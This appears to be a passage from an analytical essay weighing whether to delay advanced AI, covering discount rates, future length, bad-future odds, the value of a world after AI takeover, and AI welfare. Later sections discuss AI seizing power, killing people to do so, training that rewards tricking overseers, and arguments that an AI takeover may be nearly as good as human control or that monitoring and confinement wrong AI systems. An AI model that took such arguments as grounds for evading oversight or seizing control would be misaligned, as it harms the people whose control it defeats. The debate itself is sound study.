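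The UK Treasury's Green Book, its guide to judging public spending, has long used a discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the chance that a catastrophe or other upheaval wipes out a project's benefits, and 2% for growth. On the total view, an analyst who uses only the 0.5% needs a risk reduction of 0.9 points and accepts the delay. Adding the 1% raises the requirement to 2.7 points, and the full rate raises it to 6.4, so the delay fails the cost-benefit test. An analyst who uses the 1% and also includes a separate background risk counts the same danger twice.

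The Green Book rate falls in steps after 30 years and reaches 1% after 300. For a steady future, this lowers the 6.4 points only to about 5.8, because most of the discounted value still comes from the first few decades.

In the United States, the White House budget office sets discount rates for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. The 2003 version tells agencies to use both 3% and 7%, and lets them also test a lower positive rate when effects reach future generations. The 2023 version replaced these with 2%, declining for effects in the distant future. An executive order of January 2025 directed the office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one, which makes 3% and 7% the official rates again. On the total view, the break-even figures at these rates are about 5.5 and 13 points.

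None of these rates was designed for AI. If a successful launch raised growth to 10% a year, a planner with a γ of 1.5 and no pure time preference would discount money at 15%. Dollars after the launch would be worth little, but people's survival would matter as much as before, so an analyst should estimate the benefits of safety in lives or welfare and convert them to money only at the end.

### How long the future lasts

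Someone who rejects discounting still needs a forecast of how long humanity will survive. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, make forecasts that are far too optimistic. In 2013, Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming that Earth could support 10^16 future lives over a billion years. Thorstad replies that humanity faces existential risk every century, and would need to keep it below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, and nobody alive today can control the risk in distant centuries.

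If every later century carries the same risk, the expected length of the future is easy to work out.

| Risk per century after the launch | Expected length of the future | One point of risk is worth | Break-even for a two-year delay, total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 years | 4 years | 0.45 points |
| 1% | 9,900 years | 99 years | 0.02 points |
| 0.1% | 99,900 years | 999 years | 0.002 points |

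People who are pessimistic about later centuries therefore have less reason to reduce the risk in this one, though they often argue most strongly for doing so.

Thorstad recalculates an earlier estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that lowers the risk from engineered diseases by 1%. In one version of that estimate, the programme cost $18–50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total risk of 20% a century raises the cost to $7,100–20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000–100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

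Thorstad's correction has less effect on the worked case. If risk is 20% a century, a one-point reduction is worth 2.5 million times less than in Bostrom's arithmetic, but the 2-point reduction is still more than four times what would justify the delay. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.2% a year, so a 2% discount rate reduces the value of the future much more than Thorstad's pessimistic case does. The correction matters most for expensive policies with tiny effects on risk.

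It also assumes that later risk stays constant. Thorstad notes that people who expect high risk now can still argue that the stakes are enormous if they expect risk to fall soon to a permanently low level. Binder's model assumes that a successful AI would reduce risk in this way. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall that far, and no evidence resolves the question for AI. An estimate that includes a very long future should therefore state how it assumes the launch would affect all later risks.

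Falling fertility also reduces the number of future lives at stake. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. Demographers whom Thorstad cites project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20–30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. On the total view, the break-even figure is then 0.3–0.4 points. Thorstad reports that many demographers doubt that high-fertility groups or new technology will reverse the decline.

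These projections extend present trends over centuries, and they fit a world with advanced AI poorly. If AI prevented ordinary deaths, as in the worked case, the same number of people would be born but they would live much longer, and the stake would grow further.

### Influence that fades

The effects of a present choice may not last, even if humanity survives for a very long time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022) by considering events that would cancel the effect of having saved civilisation. Humanity might destroy itself later anyway, or, if it had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate, they reduce the value of the intervention exactly as a discount rate would.

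Tarsney compares spending $1 million on global health, which gives about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. He deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to the long-term option, such as that all human labour for a thousand years would lower the risk by only one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million would lower it by about two in 100 trillion. He also assumes that humanity will settle other stars, so the value at stake keeps growing. According to Thorstad, reducing existential risk does better in this model if the yearly rate of events that would cancel the benefit is below about 0.0135%, or 1.3% a century. With slower settlement, the threshold is about ten times lower.

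In the worked case, a rate of 0.0135% gives a break-even figure of only 0.02 points. The reduction from the delay is also a trillion times larger than what $1 million buys in Tarsney's example. Fading influence is therefore a much weaker objection to a policy that really lowers AI risk by 2 points than to a small research grant.

The length of the future is harder to judge when the rate of danger is uncertain. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the danger stays at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1%. The expected length of the future is about 1,400 years, and about 1,000 of those years come from the 1% chance. Tarsney finds that such uncertainty makes the case for long-term interventions more robust, but also makes it depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Anyone unwilling to base decisions on such probabilities should use a much shorter future in their estimates.

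### Whether an AI takeover ends the future

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that Bostrom's reasoning fits asteroids better than AI. He says that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps settle space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would kill 8 billion people but would not leave the universe empty, so he weighs those deaths directly against the lives that AI could save.

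Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. The worked case's formula for present people gives the same answers, since a one-year delay breaks even at a reduction of about 0.7 points and a ten-year delay at about 7. His estimate that nearly a billion people would die during the ten years is high, since current death rates give about 600 million.

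One commenter, David Denkenberger, replied that the argument works only if a future run by AI would have almost exactly the same value as one run by people. In the worked case, with a billion-year future and no discounting, a 2-point reduction in risk justifies two years of delay unless the two futures differ in value by less than about one part in ten million. Nobody can claim to know that they are that similar. Which future would be worth more depends partly on whether AI systems have welfare.

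Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If people would lose control anyway after another thousand years, a 2-point reduction gains 20 expected years of human control instead of 20 million. Denkenberger replied that the stakes stay astronomical unless the eventual loss of control is certain, and that even a 99.9999999% probability would not be enough to change that. His figure is too extreme for a billion-year future, because a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent control makes the 2-point reduction worth only about a week, much less than the loss from the two-year delay. A one-in-a-million chance would make it worth 20 years. Denkenberger's conclusion can therefore hold at much less extreme odds than he gave, but it still relies on the small probabilities that trouble Tarsney.

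Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, objected that people could use AI to cause extinction before AI can survive without them. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would also stop the power stations that AI depends on, so no AI civilisation would follow. An analyst can handle this by splitting the baseline risk into takeover and misuse. Barnett's argument may apply to takeover by a capable AI, but the full long-term loss still counts for misuse.

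Barnett also argues that delay would hardly lower the risk, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through use rather than through pauses. This claim is about the size of the risk reduction, not the value of the future. If he is right, delay would not be worthwhile for present people, however much weight later generations are given.

### Costs that outlast the pause

Opponents of a pause complain that some analyses count the benefits of survival over millions of years but stop counting the costs when the pause ends. Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic avoids part of this mistake by subtracting the years that delay removes from the long future, but it has no term for lasting side effects. For example, a long worldwide ban might need intrusive surveillance, and the institutions that ran the surveillance could outlive the ban.

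Even small effects of this kind can matter. On the undiscounted total view, a pause that made the whole later future 2.2% worse would cancel the benefit of cutting the risk from 10% to 8%. For present people, a permanent loss of about 0.7% would be enough. A pause could also leave behind better institutions, and a rushed launch could entrench bad ones, so including these effects could strengthen or weaken the case for a pause.

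The complaint also applies to the case for speed. Barnett says that only near-term effects should count because nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over very long periods. Charlie Guthmann, a commenter, replied that Barnett cannot claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. Guthmann also noted that many deaths come from habits that people already know are dangerous, such as smoking, so AI may prevent fewer deaths than the worked case assumes.

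## Allowing for a future that could be worse than none

A longer future makes survival more valuable only if that future is worth having, and most analysts assume that it is. The research group Forethought states this assumption openly in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, complains in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) that it "largely goes unstated". He guesses that over 90% of the longtermists he raised the question with had never considered it. Philosophers have considered the question only a little more. According to Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Derek Parfit asked in the last book published in his lifetime whether the good in all of history would outweigh the bad. His discussion was short and inconclusive, though he leaned towards yes.

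The future could be bad even if people stay in charge of it. A dictatorship might last for centuries, or settlers might spread animal farming to other planets. If AI systems run the future, it also matters whether those systems have welfare.

### The chance and the depth of a bad future

Suppose that a surviving future turns out bad with probability q, and that a bad future is k times as bad as a good one is good. Most estimates in effect set q at zero. Compared with those estimates, preventing extinction is worth

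**share of the usual value = (1 − q) − q × k**

If q is 0.3 and k is 1, survival is worth 0.4 of the usual figure. If k is 3 instead, it is worth −0.2 of that figure, so a policy that prevents extinction does harm. The sign changes at k = (1 − q) ÷ q, which is about 2.3 when q is 0.3.

| Chance of a bad future (q) | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Sign changes at k = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 99 |
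| 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −4.5 | 1 |

On the total view, this share replaces the weight w on future lives. With 25 billion future lives, the break-even risk reduction in the worked case rises from 0.3 points to 0.6 at a share of 0.4. At a share of −0.2 it rises to 3.6 points, so the 2-point reduction is no longer enough. A larger future strengthens the case for delay if the share is positive but weakens it if the share is negative. With 100 trillion future lives and a share of −0.2, the expected harm to future people would far outweigh the benefit to present ones, and no risk reduction would justify the delay.

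A negative share is not a reason to make extinction more likely. The calculation leaves out the wrong of killing people, and even writers who prioritize preventing suffering argue against trying to cause extinction. Attempts would make lesser catastrophes more likely and override what nearly everyone else values. The share can reasonably affect whether the next dollar goes towards survival or towards improving the future.

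### Reasons to expect a good future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, start by imagining today's world extended to other planets. They think that most human lives are worth living and that most lives on factory farms are not. They are unsure about wild animals but lean towards thinking that most of their lives are not worth living, because most small animals die young and painfully.

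The total depends on how much each animal counts. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the future is good if each creature's weight is proportional to its number of neurons, and bad if the weight is proportional to the square root of that number. An insect with a hundred-thousandth of a person's neurons counts for a hundred-thousandth of a person under the first rule and about a three-hundredth under the second. There are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person, so this difference is enough to change the sign of the total. Neither rule has much evidence behind it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing other inputs could reverse the sign again.

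If humanity never leaves Earth, the wild-animal argument supports the opposite conclusion. People have affected wild animals mostly by destroying their habitat, which reduces the animals' numbers. Anyone who thinks those animals' lives are bad on balance therefore has a reason to want humanity to survive.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about intentions. Future people will have powerful tools and use them to get what they want. What they want might match the values we would hold after reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. Exactly opposite values are unlikely, because there are so many possible things to want and few people today wish suffering on others for its own sake. So future people will probably put far more effort into creating what we would value than what we would hate.

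This is mainly an argument for a low k. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect selfish or indifferent people to spend most resources on things of no moral importance, so the value of a disappointing future would be fairly close to zero, while a good one could be extremely good. They don't claim that most futures will be good. If q were 60% and k only 0.1, survival would still be worth about a third of the usual figure.

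### Reasons for doubt

The worst harms people cause today are mostly side effects, such as the suffering of hens that farmers confine to produce cheap eggs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for each person, and that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. They expect factory farming to shrink as moral concern spreads and substitutes get cheaper, but acknowledge that meat consumption per person has grown for over 50 years. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large rise in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong.

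Anthis adds reasons why indifference could be harmful. Beings who can suffer may lack the power to protect themselves, as farm animals do, and technology could make such beings easy to create in vast numbers. Rival powers might threaten to create suffering to extract concessions. Suffering may also be simpler to produce than a good life, which needs many things to go right at once. If so, a future that nobody optimised for good or ill could have a value well below zero, and k would be much larger than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose.

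He sets these against reasons for hope, such as long-run declines in violence and poverty and the benefits of cooperation, and scores each argument. The total depends on how he combines the scores. About 30% of his methods give a highly negative value, 40% a weakly negative one and 30% a weakly positive one. These percentages are shares of methods, not probabilities, so an analyst can't use them as q.

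The history of farming is a serious problem for optimists, since it shows well-meaning societies causing enormous harm while their members' lives improved. But it is only one case, and people may stop farming animals once they can get the same food more cheaply. This evidence makes it hard to defend either a q of a few per cent or a confident claim that q × k exceeds 1 − q.

A common reply is that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that this option is worth little. In one of their examples, which uses made-up numbers, the future is equally likely to belong to good or indifferent people, and there is an even chance that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. The average value is about −4, on a scale where the best outcome is 100. Letting the good people refrain from settling space when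 they judge it harmful raises the average only to about −1, because indifferent people would settle it anyway. Anthis similarly objects that the reply assumes our descendants will choose well, which is the point in dispute. He also doubts that anyone could stop the expansion once settlers had spread to other stars.

### Giving suffering more weight

k depends partly on a moral judgement about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Suppose a future contains five units of happiness for each unit of suffering. If the two count equally, the net value is 4. If suffering counts five times as much, the net value is zero, and if it counts ten times as much, it is −5. Giving suffering more weight makes bad futures worse and turns some good futures into bad ones, which raises both k and q.

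Some philosophers go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. On their view, nearly any large future would be bad, because it would contain at least a few lives with such suffering. One argument for this starts from the awkward result that, on the total view, a world of only very happy people can be worse than one with any number of tortured people, if the second world also has enough lives barely worth living. But the stricter view also has an awkward result, that an empty universe would be better than one with trillions of wonderful lives and a single horrific one.

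Intuitions about these trade-offs may be unreliable in both directions. Anthis notes that evolution may have made animals fear pain too much, since one mistake can end a creature's chance to reproduce. He also thinks people avoid thinking about extreme suffering, which would make them too optimistic. He counts a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equally, so his own doubts about the future do not depend on giving suffering more weight.

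Survival can look worthwhile even to someone who cares only about reducing suffering, if people would relieve more of it than they cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about, and that, if it does, future people would spend a quarter of their altruistic effort on relieving existing suffering. They also guess that helpful efforts would outnumber cruel ones by 40 to 1. If so, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it deliberately creates. One critic guesses that the ratio is at most 10 to 1, which would reverse the result. The two effects would be equal at 21 to 1.

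If humans died out, something worse might also take our place. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if only humans died out, and sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space if nothing from Earth did. With an even chance of a replacement, someone who expects a bad human future should still prefer survival if the replacement would be more than twice as bad as that future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a replacement to be worse on average, although they accept that a civilisation with aims very unlike ours might produce little that we would count as good or bad.

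### Quality against survival

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) sets aside futures that are worse than nothing and considers how far a good future might fall short of the best feasible one. He puts the chance of surviving this century at 80% and the value of the future, if we survive, at 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible if we survive would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future if we survive from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival.

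In later essays of the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default. A society could end today's obvious evils and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

The ratio depends heavily on both inputs. Forethought's estimates range from 1.9, for a 65% chance of survival and a future half as good as it could be, to 9,801, for a 99% chance and a future 1% as good as it could be. The ratio also depends on what counts as the best feasible future, which Forethought places at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own distribution of outcomes. Suppose someone decided that the best outcomes were ten times better than they had thought, but didn't change their forecast of the default future. The default future would then be worth 1% of the best feasible one instead of 10%, and MacAskill's ratio would rise from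 36 to 396.

A bigger problem may be no easier to make progress on. Forethought estimates that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. It says that if the case for working on quality fails, it is probably because of low tractability. That seems right, because researchers can at least describe what a safer AI system would do, while almost nobody can say which action today would make the next million years 1% better.

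Forethought also points out that the futures a policy saves may be worth less than the average future, which applies directly to q. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, and a badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. A policy that prevents a catastrophe almost certainly does so in a badly run world, so the futures it saves are worth 1.9% on average, compared with 10% across both kinds of world.

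The same can happen in the worked case. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with a 2% baseline risk and a q of 10%, or reckless, with an 18% risk and a q of 50%. The baseline risk averages 10% and q averages 30%. But if a policy removes the same share of the risk in both worlds, 90% of the catastrophes it prevents are in the reckless one, so the right q for valuing the policy is 46%. At k = 1, survival is then worth 0.08 of the usual figure instead of 0.4. Forethought mentions a possible effect in the other direction, that very efficient AI could make both takeover and an excellent future more likely, but thinks it is weaker.

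### Estimates that count only present people

This matters much less on the person-affecting view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that even if creating happy people had no value, extinction would still mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the population when the paper was written. The worked case's break-even figure therefore stays at about 1.4 points.

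Present people could live through a bad future themselves if AI greatly extended their lives. If the 1,400 extra years are sure to be good, Bostrom's threshold, the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching, is 97%. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance the years are bad, and let k be how bad a bad year is relative to how good a good year is. The threshold falls only to 93% if k is 1, but if k is 3, launching is not worthwhile at any level of risk. The decision about a two-year delay changes less, as it does with risk aversion, as long as the long life is worth having on average.

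Some people think that creating a happy person is neutral but creating a miserable one is bad. On that view, the long-term future matters a great deal, because future misery counts against survival while future happiness adds nothing to its benefit. If 25 billion people would live after us and each miserable life were as bad as a present life is good, survival would do net harm if more than 32% of the future lives were miserable. With 100 trillion future lives, the threshold would be about one in 12,500.

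### Scoring a pause on both counts

The estimate can include the lasting side effects of a pause by adjusting q. Surveillance that outlived a worldwide ban would raise q, while a pause that gave governments time to agree on limits on using AI to seize power would lower it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most work to prevent extinction also promotes peace and coordination. They expect it to prevent smaller catastrophes that could leave survivors with worse values too, and estimate that preventing these is worth about half as much in the long term as preventing extinction. But they don't count this last benefit for work on misaligned AI, because they think misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a smaller disaster.

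An analyst can account for both effects by multiplying the chance of survival by the share from the formula. The table shows how small a rise in q would cancel the benefit of the two-year delay that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 92%. It uses the undiscounted total view and ignores background risk.

| q before the delay | k | Share of the usual value | Rise in q that cancels the delay's benefit |
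|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 2 | 0.1 | 0.07 points |

The less survival is worth, the more the decision depends on how the pause changes q. At a q of 30% and a k of 3, the pause does harm if it only prevents extinction, but it becomes worthwhile if it also lowers q by a little over 0.1 percentage points.

Nobody can measure a change that small, and the starting values are no better established. In 2022 Anthis called for a survey of 5 to 30 people who had read the arguments, who would each answer with a range. His own scores and MacAskill's 10% are each one author's judgement, and both say better estimates would be valuable. An analyst who can't put a number on q can still compare two pause designs that have the same effect on extinction risk, and prefer the one that gives its enforcers less lasting power.

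## Counting the welfare of AI systems

Almost every estimate so far assigns no value to a world in which AI has destroyed humanity or taken control from it. Barnett argues, however, that AI systems would outlive humanity. If so, and if they can feel pleasure and suffering, the total view counts their lives too. The loss from a takeover is then smaller than the loss from extinction if their lives are good, and larger if their lives are bad.

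A takeover also might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives several reasons why people might die in one, including that killing many of them makes it easier to seize power. In the discussion under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks a takeover is unlikely to cause extinction. He adds that extinction would not be much worse than a takeover that people survived, because AI would control the long future either way. For people alive today, however, extinction would be much worse.

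### The value of the world after a takeover

Let v be the value of the world after a takeover as a share of the value of a good human future. An empty world has a v of 0, and a world as good as the human one has a v of 1. On the total view, a launch with risk p is then worth (1 − p) + p × v. A delay lowers p but exposes humanity to the background risk b for longer, and a catastrophe of that kind leaves nothing. Setting the two options equal gives

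**break-even risk reduction ≈ years of delay × b × (1 ÷ (1 − v) − p)**

The table uses the worked case with a background risk of 0.1% a year and no discounting. The last column assumes that safety research keeps cutting the AI risk at the same yearly rate.

| Value after takeover (v) | Break-even for a two-year delay | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 points | 28 years |
| 0 | 0.18 | 22 years |
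| 0.25 | 0.25 | 19 years |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 15 years |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1 year |
| 1 or more | No reduction is enough | None |

The two-year delay removes 2 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile as long as v is below about 0.9. Below 0.5, the exact value of v hardly affects whether this delay is worthwhile, but the optimal delay shortens by about a third as v rises from 0 to 0.5.

Discounting makes v matter sooner, because a discount rate adds to b in the formula. At 0.5% a year, the break-even figure is about 1.1 points if v is 0 and about 2.3 points if v is 0.5, so the choice of v alone decides whether the delay is worthwhile. None of this affects an estimate that counts only present people, because a thriving AI civilisation does not benefit those who died in the takeover. The break-even figure for that estimate stays at about 1.4 points.

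### Arguments over how large v is

In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI's own life has value from whether the AI would do anything valuable with the future. He argued that an AI could deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxies with something worthless. Christiano thought comparing AI systems to companies was just as accurate as the optimists' comparison to our children. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

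He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. In the formula, that means v is above 0.9, the point past which the two-year delay is no longer worthwhile. He guessed that unaligned AI in general would recover about 25% of the lost value, but said more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. He still preferred aligned AI, because people who keep control can hand it over later, and losing control is irreversible.

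In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that v may be close to 1 on the total view. On this view, human preferences have no special weight. It is good for any conscious being to get what it wants, so an AI that enjoys making paperclips is no worse in this respect than a person who enjoys luxury watches. Aligned AI would therefore be better only if it led to more conscious beings or happier ones, and Barnett sees only weak reasons to expect that. Few people are total utilitarians. Most want to preserve wild habitats rather than turn them into data centres full of happy minds, and most of the animals people breed are meant to be eaten. Developers also train AI on human writing, so an unaligned AI would probably pick up many human values.

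Greenblatt replied that this argument is about the wrong source of value. An AI that runs a factory might enjoy its work, but a computer built purely to produce wonderful experiences could create far more value with the same amount of computation. Even a small share of resources deliberately devoted to good lives could then outweigh all the value that arises as a by-product of the economy. So it matters most who would devote more resources to creating good lives. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to converge on values fairly close to his own, and current training methods to leave AI systems with strange and specific ones.

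Barnett answered that an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience for selfish reasons adds as much value as one that gives such an experience to somebody else. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings are a poor source of value unless they also want there to be more of them, and gave as an example the human population of only about ten billion. But Barnett counts the small human population in favour of unaligned AI, since a few very rich people might produce less total welfare than a huge number of poorer AI systems.

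Another commenter, Rohin Shah, illustrated the case for human control with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, that humanity holds a thousand of them, including his own, and that an unaligned AI holds a random selection. An aligned AI would give his values a weight of one in a thousand, and the unaligned AI would give them one in a million on average, which makes v about 0.001. Barnett objected that the same reasoning applies to our grandchildren, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and could disappear again. Shah agreed that such drift would be bad, but he expected to have more in common with future people than with an unaligned AI.

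The toy model convincingly shows the direction of the difference, but the size of the difference comes from the assumption that an unaligned AI's values are random. If each human value had a 30% chance of surviving in an AI trained on human writing, v would be about 0.3. Nobody has measured anything like this probability for a system capable of a takeover.

People's estimates are closer together than you would expect from their arguments. In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt valued a future run by AI that had taken over at 10–30% of one under human control, and a future run by aliens at 50–90%. Barnett gave AI built tomorrow 100% if aligned and 15% if unaligned, but said he had not thought much about the exact numbers.

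| Source | v | Break-even for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's toy model | 0.001 | 0.18 points |
| Greenblatt | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Barnett, 2023 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Christiano | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Barnett, on the total view | About 1 | No reduction is enough |

Barnett's 15% reflects his whole moral outlook, including his concern for people alive now, which is why it is so far below his figure for the total view. He disagreed with Greenblatt in 2023 mainly about how much would be lost by waiting. He gave aligned AI built in 100 years only 50%, because the people, communities and values he cares about would mostly be gone by then. If that loss builds up evenly over the century, a two-year delay breaks even if it lowers risk by roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so the worked case's 2 points would be enough. Barnett still does not generally support a pause, mainly because of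 the harm to people alive now. He accepts that a brief pause could benefit them if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

Someone unsure about v should average its possible values before using the formula, and a small chance of a very bad outcome can pull the average below zero. If v is 0.25 with a probability of 90% and −5 with a probability of 10%, the average is about −0.28 and the break-even figure falls to 0.14 points. One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested that such an outcome could come about because AI systems would probably spend far more time producing things than consuming them, and fear and stress might be useful to a mind at work.

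### What a takeover reveals about the AI

The relevant AI is one that has seized power, which Greenblatt thinks is strong evidence that its developers failed to give it the values they wanted. He imagines a system that trains for the equivalent of 100 million years on low-quality text, and then on rewards that favour tricking its overseers. Barnett doubts the evidence is that strong, because evolution and culture also reward people for deceiving one another.

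Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, notes that developers try both to give an AI good values and to make it accept human control. He argues that a takeover would mainly show that the second effort failed, so the AI might still have fairly good values. He considers today's models kinder and more honest than the average person, because developers reward kindness whereas evolution often favored selfishness. But he warns that future systems will spend much more of their training on completing tasks in automated environments, which could produce AI that cares about tidy code and efficient use of resources and wastes much of the future.

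Davidson applies the same test to people. People who would seize the whole world are probably worse than average, and they may be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI with odd goals would not be. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. The note was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, where a commenter recalled that researchers he worked with had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average.

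This affects v because v is the value of the AI world divided by the value of the human future. If the human future might be bad, and is therefore worth only 0.4 of a good one, an AI world worth 0.2 of a good one has a v of 0.5. The break-even figure then rises from 0.23 to 0.38 points. If a policy prevents an AI takeover by giving a small group control of the technology, the right comparison may be with a takeover by that group. On Davidson's view, such a policy might gain nothing.

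### Whether AI systems could have welfare

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will create one. The experts gave about even odds of this happening before 2050 and a 4.5% chance of it happening before 2026. They also expected the number of digital minds to rise quickly after the first, because enough computing power to run many copies would already exist.

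The 90% may be too high for researchers in general, because many of the experts study digital minds, and people who think such minds impossible are unlikely to choose that career. The forecasts also rely on theory, since there is no agreed test for whether a computer has experiences. Behaviour is weak evidence, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Christiano had a related worry that companies could design AI systems to win people's sympathy.

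Barnett argues that consciousness is probably common among complex minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information in a similar way to animals. One commenter replied that this will not persuade people who see intelligence mainly as a process for reaching goals, because they think the part of the mind that plans and chooses needs no experiences, and an AI might consist of that part alone.

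Multiplying v by the chance that AI systems have welfare is right only if a good human future would be worth the same without digital minds. In that case, someone who thinks a conscious AI civilisation would be exactly as good as a human one could use the 73% to get a v of 0.73 and a break-even figure of 0.72 points, and the delay would still pass easily. But Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the long future was far higher if computers could run simulated people. If digital minds made the human future 100 times as valuable, that person's v would be above 0.99, because both futures would lose nearly all their value without such minds. On the undiscounted total view, then, doubts about machine consciousness do little to lower v, and what an AI would choose to create has a much larger effect.

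### Welfare as a cost or benefit of the policy

AI welfare also affects the estimate before any takeover, because policies change how many AI systems exist and how people treat them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. Many of the safety measures that laboratories use would be serious wrongs if done to a person, such as confining systems, monitoring them constantly, deceiving them in tests and rewriting their goals. A pause that gives researchers two more years for such work might lower the risk to humans while harming the systems they study.

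The entry for a pause is

**welfare effect = extra years that AI systems live because of the pause × chance that they have welfare × average welfare in those years**

Suppose the pause keeps 100 million AI systems that would otherwise not have run in confined testing for two years. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that they have welfare and that, if they do, a year of testing is as bad for them as an ordinary year is good for a person. The expected harm is 20 million life-years. The delay in the worked case saves about 50 million human lives, or 2 billion life-years at 40 years each, so the harm cancels 1% of the benefit. The harm would cancel the whole benefit if there were 10 billion systems, or 350 billion if each person saved would live for Bostrom's 1,400 years.

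These system counts are invented, but they indicate when the entry becomes important. A company can copy a program far faster than a population can grow, so a figure that seems absurd for one year may be plausible a few years later. The entry's sign can also change if the systems enjoy their work. A pause that keeps them running then has a benefit, while one that shuts them down or prevents new ones causes a loss on the total view. A strict person-affecting view would ignore the systems that a pause prevents but count existing ones, if they have welfare.

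Lasting rules about the treatment of AI matter much more than two years of testing. On the undiscounted total view, even a small lasting change matters, as with the other lasting effects of a pause. An agreement on decent treatment that made the whole human future 2.2% better would be worth as much as the reduction in risk from the delay. A rushed but successful launch could instead leave people in control of vast numbers of suffering AI workers.

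People and AI systems may not have to compete for a good future. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds might turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people can. Giving digital minds 99.99% of a far richer world, and people the rest, could be nearly as good for each side as having everything. Greenblatt would be content with using a trillionth of the future's resources to let everyone live as long as they want and keep human civilisation going, though he is sympathetic to a share as high as a thousandth. If people could reach such an arrangement by keeping control, the human future in the denominator of v would be better, so v would be lower.

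### How published models treat it

Most models leave out AI welfare. Bostrom lists digital minds with moral status among several "arcane" considerations, along with aliens and infinite ethics. He calls these relevant and important, but sets them aside because including them would obscure simpler points. Jones's models measure human consumption and survival, as do Growiec and Prettner's main calculations. Shulman and Thornley count American lives, and Gan considers only the probability of a catastrophe.

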